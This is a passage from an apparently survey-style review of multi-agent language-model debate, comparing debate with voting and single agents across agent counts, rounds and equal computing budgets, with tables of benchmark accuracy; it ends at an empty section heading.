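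They also tried starting debates with more varied answers. The system generated ten answers and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. But choosing for variety can also remove useful information about how many answers agreed. If seven of the ten answers agree on the right result and three give different wrong ones, the right answer gets only two of the five places. More variety therefore improves the outcome only if agents can recognise the right answer.

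The table shows average accuracy over the six benchmarks for teams of five agents. The debates had five rounds, counting the independent answers as the first.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
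| Varied start and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The gain over voting could come partly from better individual answers, because the debaters had extra training and the models in the voting baseline did not. A vote among the trained models would have separated the effect of better answers from that of debate. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, in which the confidence reward added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. The method also carried over to two benchmarks not used in training. On GPQA, for example, Llama scored 35.2% with trained confidence, compared with 29.0% for voting.

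Yoa and colleagues instead use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. A leader answers first, and the system checks the probabilities the model gave the tokens in its final answer. If these suggest uncertainty, the leader consults other agents one at a time and revises its answer. In 2,000 answers that two models gave to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 85.5% when the least probable token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5.

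With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A seven-way vote scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a three-agent debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. The lead over voting is four problems out of 500, so the lower token use is the more notable result. Yoa and colleagues also prove that consulting others improves accuracy, but they assume the disputed point that a correct comment makes the leader more likely to be right.

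### Training models for debate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term to the neutral model for what they call private critique, an agent's own assessment of the answers it has read. Let *δ* be the extra weight that this critique gives the correct answer, beyond the share that the agent's current belief would give it. If *S* is the agent's total weight before the round and *C* the weight that each round adds, the expected belief rises by

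*δ* / (*S* + *C*).

A positive *δ* produces upward drift, but the gain shrinks each round because the total weight *S* grows. Suppose an agent starts with a total weight of 5, reads five answers per round and gives its own critique the weight of one answer. With a constant *δ*, the fifth round then adds less than a third as much as the first. Agents' answers also become more alike as they read the same material, which makes the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then falls.

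The training method aims to increase *δ*. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program picks one that reaches the most common answer and one that reaches the second most common. The model then sees both solutions and earns a reward if its next answer is correct. A control model received the same type of reinforcement learning on individual problems, without the debates.

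The table gives average scores on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems, for five agents that voted before and after one round of debate.

| Model | Standard training, vote | Standard training, debate | Debate training, vote | Debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

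This evidence is cleaner than the confidence experiment's because the same trained agents both vote and debate. With standard training, one round of debate changed the average by less than a point in either direction, much as the neutral model predicts. After debate training, one round added 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points.

The gains varied between tests. On MATH-500, debate still lowered the trained 4B model's score from 87.0% to 85.9%. The largest gains were on competition problems, but two of those sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. The debate also used ten responses, while the vote used five. The trained 8B model averaged 65.0%, more than with debate, when it voted with 32 answers per competition problem and four per MATH-500 problem. That vote used more answers than the debate on most of the tests.

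On the three competition sets, accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then declined. Debate training increased the benefit of debating but did not prevent the decline.

### Checking the proposed answers

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a debate could gain over a majority vote. It defines recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which the majority is wrong but at least one agent starts with the right answer. The gain from debating is the number of these questions that the debate gets right, plus any it solves that no agent had right at first, minus those that the vote had right and the debate gets wrong.

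In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70. Of the 30 it gets wrong, at least one agent had the right answer to 12, and no agent had the right answer to the other 18. If debate corrects six of the 12 and one of the 18 but makes three of the 70 wrong, accuracy rises from 70% to 74%.

To describe how agents recover such answers, Zhao and colleagues add weight for evidence from checking each proposal. The checks raise belief in the correct answer only if that answer's share of the added weight is larger than the current belief in it. For example, if belief in the correct answer is 0.6, a check that gives it half of the added weight lowers that belief. Overturning a majority takes stronger evidence. If three agents support a wrong answer and one supports the right one, the check must favour the right answer over the wrong one by more than two votes' worth of evidence, assuming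 the model had no initial preference.

They tested this with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B on questions from GPQA and a corrected version of MMLU. For each combination of model and benchmark, they took 50 debates that began with both right and wrong answers. They kept the question, the proposed answers and the agent's first response fixed, and changed only the messages the agent received from its peers.

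Agents averaged 65.5% accuracy after three short messages supporting the correct answer, compared with 32.5% after neutral messages. Most of the improvement came from OLMo, which gained 56 and 58 points on the two benchmarks, while Qwen gained 14 and 4. These results show that peers can influence an agent, but they don't show that the agent can tell good advice from bad.

A second test compared correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with any statement of the answer removed. In all four combinations, the agent favoured the correct answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the incorrect reasoning. The odds it gave the correct answer differed by a factor of about seven in the combination with the smallest gap. Agents therefore respond to the content of an argument as well as the answer it gives. However, an agent that believed whatever it read would show the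 same kind of gap, because correct reasoning would push it one way and incorrect reasoning the other. Showing that correct arguments carry more weight would require measuring both shifts from a neutral starting point and comparing their sizes.

Full debates give more direct evidence of upward drift, at least for some models. Zhao and colleagues found no improvement over rounds with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. They also applied the same final judging step to the agents' answers after each round. Averaged over four teams and five benchmarks, the judge scored 76.5% on the initial answers and 78.5% after three rounds, so the exchange itself added about two points.

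Some of these teams consisted of four agents made by adding small amounts of random noise to a model's parameters, and chosen because they tended to get different questions right. Over five repeated runs, these teams scored one to two points higher on average than ordinary debates. But on MATH-500, all four OLMo teams scored lower after debating than in their initial vote, even though on 3% to 6% of the problems at least one agent had given the right answer and been outvoted.

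Results from one Qwen3-4B team show why further rounds stop helping. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the initial vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one agent had the right answer on 84.0%. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76.3%, but at least one agent had the right answer on only the same 76.3%. The debate had achieved about a third of the possible improvement, and on the questions the vote still got wrong, no agent had the right answer to spread in another round.

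## Experiments that vary the number of agents and rounds

The theorems about voting and debate depend on assumptions that real models meet only partly. It is more direct to vary the number of agents or rounds while holding the other fixed, and measure accuracy. Researchers have done this mostly on exam-style questions, with up to ten agents or ten rounds. Adding agents has usually raised accuracy a little, though in one study it lowered accuracy severely. Adding rounds beyond the first few has rarely helped much. Many of the reported effects are no larger than the measurement error.

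### The 2023 debate experiment

Du and colleagues used copies of GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds in most tests. They count the agents' initial independent answers as a round, so two rounds probably include only one exchange.

They scored four procedures on 100 arithmetic expressions, such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, and on 100 problems from GSM8K:

| Procedure | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
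| One answer | 67.0% ± 4.7 | 77.0% ± 4.2 |
| One agent revising its answer | 72.1% ± 4.5 | 75.0% ± 4.3 |
| Three-way vote | 69.0% ± 4.6 | 81.0% ± 3.9 |
| Three-agent debate | 81.8% ± 2.3 | 85.0% ± 3.5 |

The error margins look like standard errors. If so, debate's lead over voting on arithmetic is about two and a half times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the lead is real. On GSM8K the lead is four points with a standard error of about five, so it could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues later tested on the full test set and found a much smaller difference.

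Arithmetic may suit debate because agents can check each other's work line by line. Du and colleagues describe cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one. A vote on the initial answers could not have produced that result.

Debate also beat a single answer on 100 MMLU questions, by 71.1% to 63.9%. Du and colleagues gave no voting result because they considered the responses in that group of tests too hard to compare. That is a good reason for the biographies in the group, but MMLU answers are single letters and would have been easy to count.

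They then varied the number of agents and the number of rounds separately on the arithmetic problems. With two rounds, accuracy rose each time the number of agents increased. With three agents, it rose until the fourth round and then levelled off.

Some of the gain from larger teams may come from summarising their answers. These answers no longer fitted into the prompt, so ChatGPT first condensed them into a summary. In a separate test, summarising improved accuracy by itself.

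The wording of the prompt also affected how results changed with the number of rounds. Agents encouraged to hold on to their own answers took longer to agree but ended up more accurate.

*GroupDebate* repeated the experiment in 2024 with the same version of GPT-3.5. Accuracy again rose with the number of agents, though each additional agent helped less. It also rose with the number of rounds up to four, counting the independent answers as the first round, and then fell.

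### Adding agents

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy rises with the number of agents. Its "agents" are repeated samples from a model, each generated independently of the others, and a vote picks the answer. The finding therefore supports voting, but it is not evidence about conversation or debate between agents.

Chen Qian, who also led *ChatDev*, and colleagues tested the largest networks, with up to about 1,000 agents, in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025). As summarised by Li, Gu and colleagues in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), messages travel one way through a graph without loops, and each agent receives only local information, which stops the prompts from growing out of control. Performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling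 off. Adding an agent to such a graph can also lengthen the chain of revisions, so the number of agents isn't fully separate from the number of rounds.

#### Two to six agents

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran the debate procedure from 2023 on newer models. Llama-3.1-8B answered a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, answered a sample of 500 MathVista questions about charts and diagrams.

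| Agents | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

The paper concludes that more agents generally help. Going from two agents to six raised scores by 3.2 points on MATH and 3.6 on MathVista, but neither score rose steadily. On MathVista, the whole gain appeared only with the sixth agent, and five agents scored lower than two.

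The same study also tested a five-way vote with no exchange between agents. The vote scored 56.8% on MATH and 67.0% on MathVista, while five agents in debate scored 57.0% and 66.4%, a difference of one question on MATH and three on MathVista. Nearly all of the gain from using five agents instead of one on these tests seems to have been available from sampling alone. Li, Duan and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger teams to an "ensemble effect".

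#### One to ten agents

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested Llama 3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They kept the discussion at three rounds, raised the number of agents from one to ten, and ran every setting three times. A straight line fitted to the results rises slightly with the number of agents.

The 8B model, answering alone with step-by-step reasoning, scored 55.5%, while guessing would score about 50%, so the agents had little accuracy to build on. One agent drafted an answer and the others responded in turn, so they didn't start from independent answers. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that the agents often just polished the first draft.

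A version of this procedure called Collective Improvement raised accuracy by 7.4 points on average across the voting methods. In it, every agent first answers alone and then sees only the solutions from the previous turn, with no other discussion. Teams that work this way are more like those of Du and colleagues, so a curve for the original discussion format may be a poor guide to their results.

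#### A peak, or just a decline

Li, Gu and colleagues propose a general law that accuracy rises to a peak and then falls as more copies of a model join a team. In their system, agents speak in a fixed order and read everything said so far. After three rounds, the first agent writes the final answer from the full transcript, without a vote. They tested one to eight agents on six MMLU subjects and a set of analogy questions.

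Qwen2.5-72B's results come closest to the proposed shape. On abstract algebra, it scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. This version of the experiment used neutral filler text to keep the total prompt length constant, so longer prompts cannot explain the decline. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute it to coordination overhead.

But each subject had only 17 questions, run three times, so the scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. The fall from 37 to 33 is too small to support a general law.

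The Llama-3.1-70B results are much stronger evidence, but for a curve without the proposed peak. Going from one agent to eight lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 25.5% on formal logic, from 52.9% to 25.5% on abstract algebra and from 56.9% to 27.5% on computer science. Guessing among four options would score 25%. Accuracy on philosophy fell from 94.1% with one agent to 60.8% with four, then rose to 74.5% with eight. A single agent did best in all four subjects. The law formally covers only systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat one agent, so it excludes cases where every larger team does worse.

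One of their transcripts shows how such a team can fail. Three agents had to find every root of *x*⁵ + 3*x*³ + *x*² + 2*x* modulo 5, which a single agent could have done by testing the numbers 0 to 4 in order. They correctly found that 0 is a root and 1 is not. In the second round, an agent tested 2 with the wrong polynomial. No agent noticed the error, and none tested 3 or 4. By the third round, another agent was describing the polynomial as *x*³ + 2*x* + 1, and the discussion ended with the answer 0, missing the other root, 4.

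Li, Gu and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-70B in an AutoGen group chat. Eight agents scored 86.7% on philosophy in the group chat, compared with 74.5% in the fixed-order system. On abstract algebra, accuracy was 75% with four and five agents but 50% with six. Neither percentage is possible with 51 answers, so the scores probably leave some answers out. Even so, the format of the conversation seems to matter about as much as the number of agents.

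### Adding rounds

The newer studies agree more about rounds than about agents. Kaesberg and colleagues had three agents talk for one to ten rounds before voting. The fitted line for accuracy slopes slightly downwards, although accuracy jumped in the tenth round. They then asked agents to challenge a finished answer. Agents that could see the discussion challenged the answer less often, with a drop of about 60% on StrategyQA. The challenges did not improve results overall.

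In *M3MAD-Bench*, accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as rounds were added, and on MATH it declined slightly after the first few. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern across rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* also examined 100 failed debates. In 65 of them, agents had reinforced one another's mistakes, and another round would have continued this. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer but the final step did not select it.

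#### Judging etiquette

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, tested debate on a task that depends less on calculation. Two agents, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether the behaviour in each story was socially acceptable in that country. If they still disagreed after the debate, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, decided.

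| Rounds | Final decision | Gemma agent | Llama agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 76.7% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 76.3% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 77.9% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 78.5% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 78.1% | 63.1% |

One round gave the best final score, but the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the final scores are essentially the same for every number of rounds. Of the two agents, Gemma improved slightly with a longer debate, while Llama got worse, mainly because it sometimes got stuck in loops.

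The first round helped the smaller models, such as Gemma-2-9B, which scored 68.9% alone and 76.7% after one exchange. The benefit to the whole system is doubtful, because the judge model scored 79.2% alone and 80.1% after reflecting on its own answer.

#### Optimisation problems with a solver

Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *From Soliloquy to Agora* that the first round of debate has a large effect. Their system, Agora-Opt, turns a written business problem into a mathematical model and then into code, which a solver program runs. Two teams do this separately, one using GPT-4o and the other DeepSeek-V3. They debate only if a solution fails to run or their results differ. Each team then reads both solutions, revises its own and runs the code again, for up to three rounds.

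On ComplexLP, a set of difficult linear programming problems, accuracy rose from 54.1% with no debate to 79.3% after one round. Later rounds added little on most tests. On IndustryOR, a harder set based on industrial problems, accuracy rose from 71% after the first round to 74% after the third. On the easier NL4Opt, it fell from 93.4% after the second round to 92.5% after the third.

Debate probably did not cause the jump on ComplexLP, because the zero-round baseline seems to have left out most of the system. The baseline's 54.1% is exactly what GPT-4o scores with a plain prompt, without the team's division into roles or its memory of solved problems. With both, the GPT-4o team scored 79.3% before any debate.

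Comparing the full system with the better of its two teams gives a fairer estimate. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 81.1% on ComplexLP, from 71% to 74% on IndustryOR and from 63% to 70% on OPT-Principled, a set of especially hard problems assembled by Lin and colleagues. Part of the gain comes from a store of past debates that the teams can consult. Without it, the scores were 80.2%, 72% and 67%, so the debate itself added about one to four points.

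On OPT-Principled, both teams started out wrong on 34% of the problems, and debate corrected about a quarter of those, which choosing between the teams' initial answers could not have done. The solver may have helped by giving the agents new information after every revision, which they don't get when debating exam questions.

One round may not be enough for agents to agree, because they can swap approaches. In a problem about buying paint at the lowest cost, one team allowed fractions of a can and found a cost of $68.06, while the other required whole cans and found $78.00. In the first round, each team read the other's work and adopted its approach, so they still disagreed. They swapped back in the second round. In the third, both settled on whole cans, which was the correct reading.

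### The results side by side

| Study | Models and task | Range tested | Best value | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | Agents, to five or more | Largest team | Steady rise |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | Rounds, past four | Four | Rise, then level |
| *GroupDebate* | GPT-3.5, reasoning and mathematics | Rounds, past four | Four | Rise, then fall |
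| Kaesberg and colleagues | Llama 3, StrategyQA | 1–10 agents | No clear peak | Slight rise |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Llama 3, StrategyQA | 1–10 rounds | No clear peak | Slight fall, with a jump at ten |
| Li, Duan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 2–6 agents | Five | 3.6 points above two agents |
| Li, Duan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 2–6 agents | Six | 3.6 points above two agents |
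| Li, Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, abstract algebra | 2–8 agents, fixed prompt length | Four | 11.8 points above two agents, 7.8 above eight |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, formal logic | 1–8 agents | One | 33.3 points above eight agents |
| Ki and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, etiquette | 1–5 rounds | One | 1.2 points between best and worst |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, IndustryOR | 0–3 rounds | Three | 3 points above one round |

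### Why the curves disagree

Sampling noise explains much of the variation in these results. If five team sizes each have a true accuracy of 55%, and each is tested on a different random sample of 500 questions, the best and worst scores will differ by about five points on average. Giving every team the same questions reduces this noise, as long as the agents mostly repeat their answers from run to run. But the best and worst scores on MATH in *M3MAD-Bench* differed by only 3.6 points, and with 17 questions per subject, accuracy can follow almost any pattern as the number of agents changes. The number of agents that scores best in one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of the best number in another.

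The effect of further discussion also depends on how difficult the task is. When a model nearly always gets a question right, discussion can correct few errors and can introduce new ones, as may have happened on NL4Opt. Adding agents makes a mistake harder to correct if most of them share it. The clearest gains from debate came on tasks where agents were often wrong but could check a proposed answer, such as GPT-3.5's arithmetic and the optimisation problems.

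The studies also differ in what each agent reads, so adding an agent or a round doesn't change the same thing in every study. In Li, Gu and colleagues' system, eight agents produce 24 messages in three rounds, and the agent that writes the answer has to make sense of them all. Kaesberg and colleagues limit each agent's memory to at most two turns, so an agent in the tenth round no longer has access to most of the discussion. Du and colleagues found that in long debates their models attended mainly to the latest messages.

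Using smaller groups and summaries can change the result even when the numbers of agents and rounds stay the same. *GroupDebate* divides the agents into groups that debate internally and pass summaries to one another. With eight agents and four rounds on MMLU, four groups of two were 17% more accurate than two groups of four and used 10% fewer tokens. Few of the experiments that varied the number of agents found an effect that large.

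Token use rises in all of these experiments as agents or rounds are added. In *GroupDebate*, going from one agent to eight over four rounds multiplied the number of tokens by 36 on GSM8K, 44 on arithmetic and 49 on MMLU. Four agents debating for five rounds raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 88%, but used 90 times as many tokens as a single agent. Higher accuracy with more agents therefore doesn't show that adding agents was the best use of the extra tokens.

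## Comparisons at equal computing cost

A team of agents may beat a single answer because it uses more computation. Researchers test this by giving one model the same number of tokens, calls or samples as the team. In most of these tests, the team loses its advantage or scores a few points lower than the single model. The exceptions often involve weak baselines, very tight limits on computation or a measure of computation that favors teams, but a few are harder to dismiss.

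### Better settings and better prompts

Two early studies found that which method did best depended heavily on settings and prompts. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared debates with other methods on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-3.5 and recording each method's dollar cost, number of model calls and running time. No method was best on all seven sets. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the debate method of Du and colleagues reached 64% at its best settings. Medprompt, which combines independent answers without debate, reached 65% at lower cost. The two-sided debate with a judge came last, at 58%.

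In judged debate, the second debater is told to disagree even when the first answer is right. Smit and colleagues therefore told it to agree a certain percentage of the time. Adjusting this percentage improved accuracy by about 15% on 376 of the MedQA questions. Setting it to 90% moved judged debate from last place to first on the full test. More disagreement worked better on a set of 50 arithmetic problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The 90% setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral, an open model.

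The judged debate's first place on MedQA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions used for tuning were also part of the test. When Smit and colleagues chose each method's settings using other datasets, the judged debate was the only method that did not beat a single agent on medical questions. On non-medical questions, only the judged debate and self-consistency beat a single agent.

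Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the incentives in the prompts. They argue that agents competing to win send misleading messages, and that agents seeking consensus drop useful objections. Their protocol, which asks agents for informative and truthful messages, detected errors better than earlier forms of debate. This result does not show that debate outperforms a single model with the same computing budget.

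A better prompt can help a single agent more than debating does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-3.5 on commonsense, arithmetic and logic questions. Without a worked example in the prompt, three debating agents averaged 71.7% and a single agent 67.4%. With an example, the single agent averaged 75.6% and the debate 73.9%. On the logic questions, the largest of the three sets, the single agent led by only two questions out of 460. The example therefore let it roughly match the debate with only one call. Six debating agents scored lower on average than three, with or without the example.

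### One model with the team's thinking budget

Tran and Kiela ran the most direct test of equal thinking budgets. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose answers require combining several facts. The prompts contained no documents, so the models had to recall the facts. A single agent received the whole budget in one call, while teams divided it among their workers. There were five team designs:

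- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers carry them out in turn, and another agent writes the final answer.
- **Parallel subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts for workers to solve at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each receive the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one.
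- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one.

Tran and Kiela expected the single agent to outperform the team, based on the data processing inequality. An agent with the full context could always generate the team's messages itself and turn them into an answer using the team's rule.

An agent may read its context *C* imperfectly, so *C̃*(*α*) denotes the part it can effectively use at degradation level *α*. If *α*₁ < *α*₂, then *I*(*Y*;*C̃*(*α*₁)) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*C̃*(*α*₂)), so more degradation never adds information about the answer *Y*. But a team's messages come from the full context *C*, so the inequality does not establish whether they carry less information than *C̃*(*α*). A team might therefore outperform a single agent if degradation is high enough.

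The table shows average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Thinking budget | One agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

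The single agent leads at every budget from 500 tokens up. Debate and parallel roles almost catch up at the largest budgets, but they use more of the budget. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Qwen agent used 1,462 on average and scored 27.1%, while the debate used 4,465 and scored 24.4%.

The published confidence intervals look too narrow for the number of questions, but the question-by-question results still support the single agent's lead over the sequential team. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions at the 1,000-token budget, Gemini Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. For Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. The sequential team considered more possible people, places and other entities (about twice as many with Gemini) and often drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions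 that only the single Gemini agent got right, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final reply did not.

Debate outscored the standard single agent at all six token budgets in one setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At 1,000 tokens, debate scored 44.4% and the single agent 41.3%, although Google's software reported fewer thinking tokens for the debate (661) than for the single agent (816). Asking the single agent for a longer analysis closed the gap at 2,000 tokens, but not at 5,000 or 10,000.

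The sequential team had no advantage over a single agent when both used a stronger model. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

Tran and Kiela also tested degradation by corrupting Qwen's reasoning before it wrote an answer. Replacing 70% of the reasoning tokens with random ones lowered the single agent's score from 26.0% to 20.0%, while the sequential team's barely changed, from 22.9% to 22.5%. A team can outscore a single agent, as the theory allows, but in this test it did so only after severe corruption. With 30 irrelevant sentences inserted instead, the single agent still led by 25.6% to 23.3%. Because the experiment damaged the model's own reasoning, it is weak evidence of how teams and single agents compare on long documents.

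### Requested tokens and actual tokens

With Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, the sequential team led 46.2% to 33.3% at a budget of 100 tokens but trailed 50.7% to 55.1% at 1,000. The lead at 100 tokens may arise because Google's software treats the requested budget as a guide, not a strict limit. Tran and Kiela therefore also recorded the thinking tokens that Google reported and an estimate based on the visible reasoning text.

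| Requested | System | Reported | Visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One agent | 89 | 197 | 33.3% |
| 100 | Sequential team | 73 | 753 | 46.2% |
| 1,000 | One agent | 535 | 363 | 55.1% |
| 1,000 | Sequential team | 517 | 654 | 50.7% |

At the smallest budget, the team produced nearly four times as much visible reasoning as the single agent, although Google reported slightly less thinking for the team. Teams make several calls, and each call can exceed its small share of the budget.

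Two other results suggest that this extra reasoning explains much of the lead. Asking the single agent for a longer analysis raised its score at 100 tokens from 33.3% to 42.7%. With the two open models, which stayed within the 100-token limit, the sequential team led by only 0.7 to 3.4 points.

At large budgets, the mismatch is reversed. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens for a single Gemini Flash agent on MuSiQue, Google reported 1,687, but the visible text contained only about 359. The model may do some reasoning that users can't see, so neither count is a reliable measure of computation. Tran and Kiela matched the requested budgets because they could control only those numbers.

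### Separating samples, thinking and coordination

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out a general method for these comparisons. It distinguishes three ways to use extra computation. "More samples" means generating independent answers and taking a vote. "More thinking" means continuing one line of work, in which each call receives only that line's earlier output. "More agents" means at least one call receives output from another line.

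For a team of *N* agents, the method splits the gain over a single answer into three parts:

team − single answer = (*N*-way vote − single answer) + (equal-token vote − *N*-way vote) + (team − equal-token vote).

The difference in results between a multi-agent team and a single agent can be divided into three parts: the benefit of sampling once per agent, the benefit of using the team's remaining tokens for more samples, and the effect of coordination. Measuring the effect of extra thinking requires a separate baseline, a single agent that reasons for longer.

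Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the split between the effects of voting and debate with averages from Choi and colleagues' tables. A single answer scored 67.0%, a five-way vote scored 7.6 points more, and a debate scored 3.1 points less than the vote. The 7.6-point gain is Choi and colleagues' own result, so it does not independently confirm that voting accounts for the benefit of debate.

To find the equal-token vote, let *R* be the number of exchange rounds and *r* the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If agents read only their peers' latest answers, the debate costs as much as

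*N*(*R*+1) + *RN*(*N*−1)*r*

independent samples. For five agents and three exchanges, that is 20 + 60*r*. With 400-token answers to a 400-token question, *r* is one half and the debate should face a 50-way vote. The 95-way vote calculated earlier assumed no question text and had agents reread their own answers as well.

The team and the baseline don't always have to use exactly the same amount of computation. If a baseline uses no more than the team and scores at least as well, it rules out a benefit from coordination on that test. To show a benefit, the team has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much computation as it does. If the team beats a baseline that uses less, the result doesn't establish whether coordination helped.

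#### Nine studies re-examined

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including those of Choi, Smit, and Tran and Kiela. In 474 comparisons with voting or resource-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of them. The average difference was negative in all eight studies that supplied these comparisons. Where a study reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline, teams beat the single answer 123 times, but in 53 of those cases they did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

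The pooled statistical model estimates that the log odds of a correct answer are 0.195 lower for teams than for baselines, with a 95% interval from 0.067 to 0.323 lower. If a baseline is right 60% of the time, the team would be right about 55% of the time. The predicted range for a team in a new study is much wider, from about 47% to 63%, so a study in which the team does better than the baseline would not be surprising.

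These averages describe a small, hand-picked collection of nine studies. Six were sceptical audits, and one of the nine supplied over a third of the configurations. Teams in the collection scored 3.2 points below even single answers, which suggests that many of them were weak. Results also depend on who runs the test. One automatically designed system beat its developers' baselines by 8.9 points but scored 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit.

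The evidence from resource-matched baselines is even more limited. It shows an average deficit of 1.2 points, but 96 of its 114 comparisons come from Tran and Kiela. Half of those 96 involve the sequential team, which counts as extra thinking under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own definitions because it follows a single line of work. Excluding that half changes the average for Tran and Kiela's study from −0.7 points to +0.2. The +0.2 average matches their debate results, which include the doubtful lead at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens and above, debate averaged 1.4 points below the single agent.

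#### A new test with one small model

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five agents answered each question and then exchanged answers twice. They scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate. Voting on the five agents' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and scored 0.8 points lower.

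Debate also made mistakes harder to detect, because all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Replacing the agents' messages with answers to other questions lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, which is consistent with the earlier irrelevant-text experiment.

The experiment could not measure the benefit of extra thinking. Llama-3.1-8B has no thinking mode, and the prompt to think more made it use slightly fewer tokens than the ordinary prompt did.

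In a second task, five agents with partly different information had to choose among four candidates. All the agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. Debate chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 independent answers that used nearly as many tokens. Accuracy was higher still, at 24.8%, when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other cases, so debate's lead over voting is not evidence that the agents benefited from one another's information. That version used 48% more tokens than debate. Random guessing would score 25%. A single agent with all ten criteria scored 92.5% using 777 tokens, while debate used 23,604. The debating agents shared all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

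### Results that favour teams

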